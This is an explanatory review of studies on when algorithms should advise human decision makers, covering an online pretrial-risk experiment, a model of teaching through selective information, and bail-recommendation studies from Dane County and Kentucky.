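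classification disparity = share of non-violators × (black false-positive rate − white false-positive rate) + share of violators × (white false-negative rate − black false-negative rate)

A value of 0 means the gaps are absent or cancel out, and a positive value means the errors favour white defendants overall. The disparity was 0.145 in Learned and 0.152 in Update, so selective advice left it almost unchanged. The gap in false positives widened by about 3 points, and the gap in false negatives narrowed by nearly 8. Disparity was lower in Omniscient (0.138), Random (0.102) and No Advice (0.094).

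The algorithm had the highest disparity of all. Race was not one of its inputs, but the inputs it used differ by race. Black defendants in the pool had an average of 4.6 prior arrests and white defendants 2.2, and 30.3% of black defendants had previously failed to appear in court, compared with 13.9% of white defendants. An accurate forecaster would also rate more black defendants as high risk when their recorded violation rate is higher, and some of those defendants would commit no violation. The measure therefore cannot separate biased judgement from differences in recorded risk. Both kinds of advice did move people's errors towards the algorithm's pattern.

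Green and Chen had found a racial gap in how much advice influenced participants when it raised a prediction. In the second study, that gap was 0.38 when participants saw the risk assessment alongside the profile, and 0.07 in Update. Noti and Chen found the gap again in their own Update condition, but not in Learned or Omniscient.

This is encouraging, but it covers only the cases where participants saw advice. If the trained policy rarely showed upward corrections, a gap in how people responded to them would be harder to detect. The policy could also advise at different rates for black and white defendants. Its inputs exclude race but include the participant's initial prediction, which the defendant's race may already have influenced.

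## How people relied on the advice and learned from it

Participants mostly kept their own predictions in Update, where they saw the risk assessment every time, but mostly adopted the advice in the three conditions where it appeared only sometimes. The table combines the response measures from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with two figures calculated from its published rates. The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the participant switched to exactly the algorithm's number, excluding cases where they had already entered it.

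| | Cases with advice | Advice influence | Acceptance rate | Advice closer to the outcome, when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 100% | 0.321 | 30.5% | 42% |
| Random | 25% | 0.769 | 68.3% | 52% |
| Learned | 37% | 0.810 | 73.5% | 65% |
| Omniscient | 39% | 0.787 | 72.3% | 100% |

People tended to either adopt the advice exactly or not follow it at all. In Update, participants adopted it exactly in 30.5% of cases. These cases account for nearly all of the average influence of 0.321, so in the remaining cases participants hardly moved toward the advice on average.

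Participants in Random, Learned and Omniscient followed the advice about equally strongly, with no statistically significant differences. Yet the advice was more accurate than the person's own prediction about half the time in Random and every time in Omniscient. People who could tell good advice from bad would have followed it much more often in Omniscient than in Random, so the reliability problem that Green and Chen identified seems to have persisted. In Learned, the policy chose when to show advice, and participants accepted most of the advice they saw.

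### Whether scarcity explains the stronger response

Noti and Chen looked for the cause within Random, where the amount of advice varied between participants largely by chance. Participants who received less frequent advice tended to follow it more. Advice frequency had a correlation of −0.23 with the acceptance rate and −0.29 with advice influence. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. They conjecture that people grow used to frequent advice and see rare advice as more valuable, but say that explaining the effect needs further research.

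The correlations are too strong to be due to chance, but they are modest. Differences in how often people received advice account for about 5% of the variation in acceptance and 8% of the variation in influence. Noti and Chen also note that the trend could explain the whole gap between Random and Update if it continued up to advice in every case. That is a long extrapolation, because people in Random each saw 50 cases and received advice in a quarter of them on average. By chance, nearly all of them would have received it in roughly 13% to 37% of cases. Whether the trend continues in a straight line to 100% cannot be determined from these data.

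Framing probably explains little of the gap, though Noti and Chen raise the possibility that it contributed. Participants in Learned were warned that a prediction was "likely to have high error", which gave them a reason to change it however often they received advice. Participants in Update saw no such warning. Those in Random didn't either, but they still moved 77% of the way to the algorithm's estimate on average, even though Noti and Chen had told them that the system chose the cases at random.

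Random also differed from Update in presenting the algorithm as an "algorithmic assistant", and possibly in how participants gave their answers. The paper describes people in Random as either accepting the advice or editing their prediction, and people in Update as either revising their prediction or keeping it. If accepting the advice took less effort in Random, that alone could have raised the acceptance rate.

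The negative correlation within Random could also arise without anyone growing tired of advice, a possibility Noti and Chen do not discuss. The system was meant to advise in 30% of cases but gave no advice when the participant had already entered the algorithm's number, so the actual rate was about 25%. Participants who often agreed with the algorithm therefore received less advice, and they may also have been the ones most inclined to trust it. Following the advice could also reduce how much of it a participant received, because someone who follows it closely learns to predict like the algorithm and so matches it more often.

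How much of the correlation this explains depends on how widely participants differed in their agreement with the algorithm, which the paper does not report. The published data should allow a simple check, because when the person and the algorithm disagreed, only the random draw determined whether advice appeared. If people who got advice in a smaller share of those cases still followed it more, the scarcity effect would be better supported.

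The personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues offers some outside evidence. They tested whether people are more confident in an AI's advice when the AI sometimes stays silent, as they would be if rarity made advice seem valuable. They found no significant effect on confidence, either overall (p = 0.112) or among self-rated experts (p = 0.489). But self-rated experts accepted constant advice less and less, which fits the other half of the conjecture, that people get used to it. This evidence makes habituation the more plausible explanation, though perhaps only for people who think they know the subject.

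### Whether participants learned to predict better

As in the 2019 experiment, differences between conditions in the initial predictions must come from what people had picked up on earlier cases, apart from chance differences between the groups. Noti and Chen measured how often the initial prediction was at least as close to the outcome as the algorithm's estimate:

| | Initial prediction at least as close as the algorithm's |
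|---|---|
| No Advice | 52.5% |
| Random | 56.8% |
| Update | 58.0% |
| Omniscient | 60.6% |
| Learned | 62.5% |

All four groups with advice did significantly better than No Advice. The rate rose significantly between the first 25 cases and the last 25 only in the Learned and Omniscient groups. As it rose, the trained policy gave less advice. Noti and Chen compare this to training wheels, which a learner needs less and less.

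The improvement was much weaker when measured against what the defendants actually did. Only the Learned and Omniscient groups made better initial predictions than the No Advice group on both the linear and quadratic scores, and only the Omniscient group kept improving on both as the experiment went on. Noti and Chen suggest that people were learning imperfectly from an imperfect algorithm, since they never saw the outcomes, and that 50 cases may be too few for the effect to show.

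The measure may be another reason for the discrepancy. It is based on whether the participant or the algorithm came closer to the outcome, and because most defendants commit no violation, it favours low predictions. The algorithm never gave an estimate of 0%, so a participant who knew nothing about the defendants and entered 0% for all of them would have come closer than the algorithm whenever there was no violation. In this pool, that is just over two thirds of the time, which is higher than the rate in Learned.

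Participants in Learned may have moved some way in this direction. If the trained policy mostly showed estimates lower than their own, as its label suggests, the obvious lesson was to predict lower. Doing so would raise the rate in the table and make the policy advise less, since it would tend to withhold upward corrections. The paper does not report the average initial prediction early and late in the experiment, which would show whether this happened. Predicting lower is an improvement, up to a point, for unaided people who overestimate risk, but it is a much simpler lesson than learning which defendants are risky.

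The experiment also had no final stage without advice, so it can show that people's first guesses changed while they were receiving advice, but not whether the improvement would have lasted after the advice stopped.

### Learning from the algorithm or copying it

People's predictions can become more like an algorithm's without the people understanding the task any better. Noti and Chen compared the distribution of initial predictions in each condition with the distribution of the algorithm's estimates, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was 0.92 in No Advice, 0.52 in Random, 0.47 in Learned, 0.41 in Omniscient and 0.32 in Update. Initial predictions in Update were therefore the most like the algorithm's, although participants in that condition followed its advice least on any given case. They had seen its estimates 50 times, compared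 with about 18 times in Learned.

The clearest example is how often participants predicted zero risk. Unaided participants entered 0% in 10.5% of cases. In Learned, 11.0% of initial predictions were 0%, compared with 2.17% in Update. The algorithm never estimated 0%, so Update participants who entered it saw a higher number every time, and most of them stopped entering it.

Noti and Chen regard participants' predictions of 0% as a human strength that constant advice weakened. In the No Advice and Learned conditions, participants scored better on the cases where they predicted 0% than they did overall. But those cases may have been easier. If a defendant's true risk is 15%, predicting 0% gives an expected quadratic score of 0.85, well above the No Advice average of 0.719, but predicting 10% or 20% would give 0.87. A participant who correctly recognizes a low-risk defendant can therefore score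 above average while still predicting too extreme a number.

Noti and Chen also made a fairer comparison, between people and the algorithm on the same cases. They found it unclear whether the algorithm did any better when unaided participants predicted 0%. The answer depends on the score. The linear score favours extreme answers, but under the quadratic score 0% beats 10% only if the risk is below 5%, and the algorithm rated no defendant that low. Keeping the 0% predictions is therefore a strength under the quadratic score only if people could recognise very low-risk defendants whom the algorithm missed. The only extra information they had was race and gender.

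Participants in Learned may also have kept predicting 0% because they rarely saw advice that contradicted it. Any correction to a prediction of 0% is upward, and the policy probably withheld most upward corrections for low-risk defendants. If so, the policy would preserve bad habits as well as good independent judgement.

### A model of when teaching is worth the cost

Noti and Chen trained their policy on a label that doesn't account for what a person might learn from advice and apply to later cases. Noti addressed this omission in a later theoretical paper with Kate Donahue, Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025). They model an algorithm that chooses which information a person sees, taking into account that the person will learn from using it.

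Their main example is a doctor who predicts a patient's risk of infection from test results. Each test has a true weight *a*, which is how much its result should move the prediction, and the doctor believes that the weight is *h*. Test results are independent and put on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the doctor's estimate of the average risk is right, the expected squared error is:

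error = sum of *a*² over the tests not used + sum of (*a* − *h*)² over the tests used

Using a test gives the doctor the information in it but also introduces any error the doctor makes in reading it. A test with a positive true weight helps only if the weight the doctor gives it is between 0 and twice the true one. Above that range, the doctor overreacts so much that seeing the result does more harm than good.

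The example has three tests:

| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the best choice is tests 2 and 3, with an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Using all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than using none (0.14). Test 1 is the most informative, but this doctor misreads it badly.

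Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With only tests 2 and 3, the error falls to 0.09 and stays there, because the doctor never learns test 1's true weight. With all three tests, the error falls to 0. The cautious choice of tests 2 and 3 still has the lower total error after two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but it has the higher total after three (0.2725 against 0.2525).

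A patience parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the algorithm should give to future errors. Each patient's error counts for that fraction of the previous patient's, so a value near 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. In this example, with an endless series of patients, using all three tests is better when the parameter exceeds 0.64.

Noti and colleagues prove that some fixed selection of tests is always optimal, so the algorithm gains nothing by starting with tests the doctor understands and moving to harder ones later. The doctor learns a test only by using it, so waiting does not make a harder test easier to learn, while practice with the familiar tests makes them more attractive to keep using. If postponing the harder test is worthwhile now, it will be at least as worthwhile next time, and the algorithm should never switch. Noti and colleagues also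 show that the best selection becomes more informative as patience increases, and that a patient enough algorithm always chooses the most informative tests. Faster learning has a similar effect.

The model's conflict between helping now and teaching for later also applies to the 2023 system. A policy that withholds advice whenever the person seems likely to do well on the current case may also withhold the examples from which that person would have learned most. But the result does not mean that an advising policy should be fixed, because the model differs from the 2023 system. In the model, the algorithm selects the inputs to a prediction and never reveals its own estimate, whereas the 2023 system gives people the full profile and decides whether to add its estimate. The value of a test in the model is also an average over patients, so the doctor never needs it more in one case than in another.

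The model optimistically assumes that the doctor's weights approach the true ones with enough practice. The main analysis also assumes that the algorithm has access to both the true weights and the doctor's beliefs. Noti and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that people learn through repeated interaction with an algorithm, but participants in that experiment improved only weakly when measured against real outcomes. If people mainly imitate what they see, a patient algorithm will gain less than the model predicts.

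### How judges respond to recommendations

Noti and Chen caution that their participants were online workers and that judges or clinicians may behave differently. Two studies from real courts measured what happened when judicial officers received an algorithm's recommendation, though neither tested selective advice of the kind in Learned.

The first is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest, court commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the recommendation raised commissioners' agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage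 points but did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it required cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime without it, or if it released someone without a deposit who then committed a new crime.

Courts cannot observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it. The two groups can still be compared because random assignment gives both, on average, the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released without a deposit. If fewer of these people in one group received such a release, more of them must have received unnecessary cash bail.

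The commissioners changed few decisions even though the advice was already fairly scarce, appearing in only half their hearings. This suggests that occasional advice will not by itself produce the high acceptance rates seen among online workers, who had little other information and only a small bonus at stake. It does not refute the scarcity effect, since the trial had no group that received constant advice.

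Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial data to estimate when a court should provide recommendations. The best rule they found showed recommendations only for people with a flag for violent crime and relatively high risk scores for both missing court and committing a new crime. They estimated that this rule would reduce the rate of wrong decisions by one case in a hundred compared with never showing a recommendation. The trial did not test the rule, which uses only the risk scores and not an initial prediction by the commissioner.

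Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The recommendations changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released without a deposit when the commissioner saw the recommendation, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the group with recommendations were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, and the recommendations had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

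Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. The second matters for any system that aims to improve predictions. In Noti and Chen's experiment, better predictions scored higher by definition, but in a court they may change nothing if the available decisions have little effect on what people do.

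*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a much larger response in about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges could already find out whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. Albright compared how decisions changed for those defendants and for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, and also examined cases just on either side of the cut-off for the recommendation.

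For defendants near the cut-off, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 30% to 40%. These are relative increases from a low base, since only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off had been released this way. The estimate accounts for the law's additional requirement that judges consider the risk ratings. Albright estimates that judges had already been doing so in about 80% of cases.

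The recommendation told judges almost nothing new about the defendant, so better information is unlikely to explain its effect. Albright's results fit another explanation, that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces if a released defendant commits a crime. Online workers face no such blame, so advice influence in Noti and Chen's experiment cannot capture this motive. The motive could matter a great deal for selective advice. A judge who is used to citing a recommendation might become more cautious when the system gives none, even though the lack of advice is supposed to mean that the judge's own prediction is good enough.
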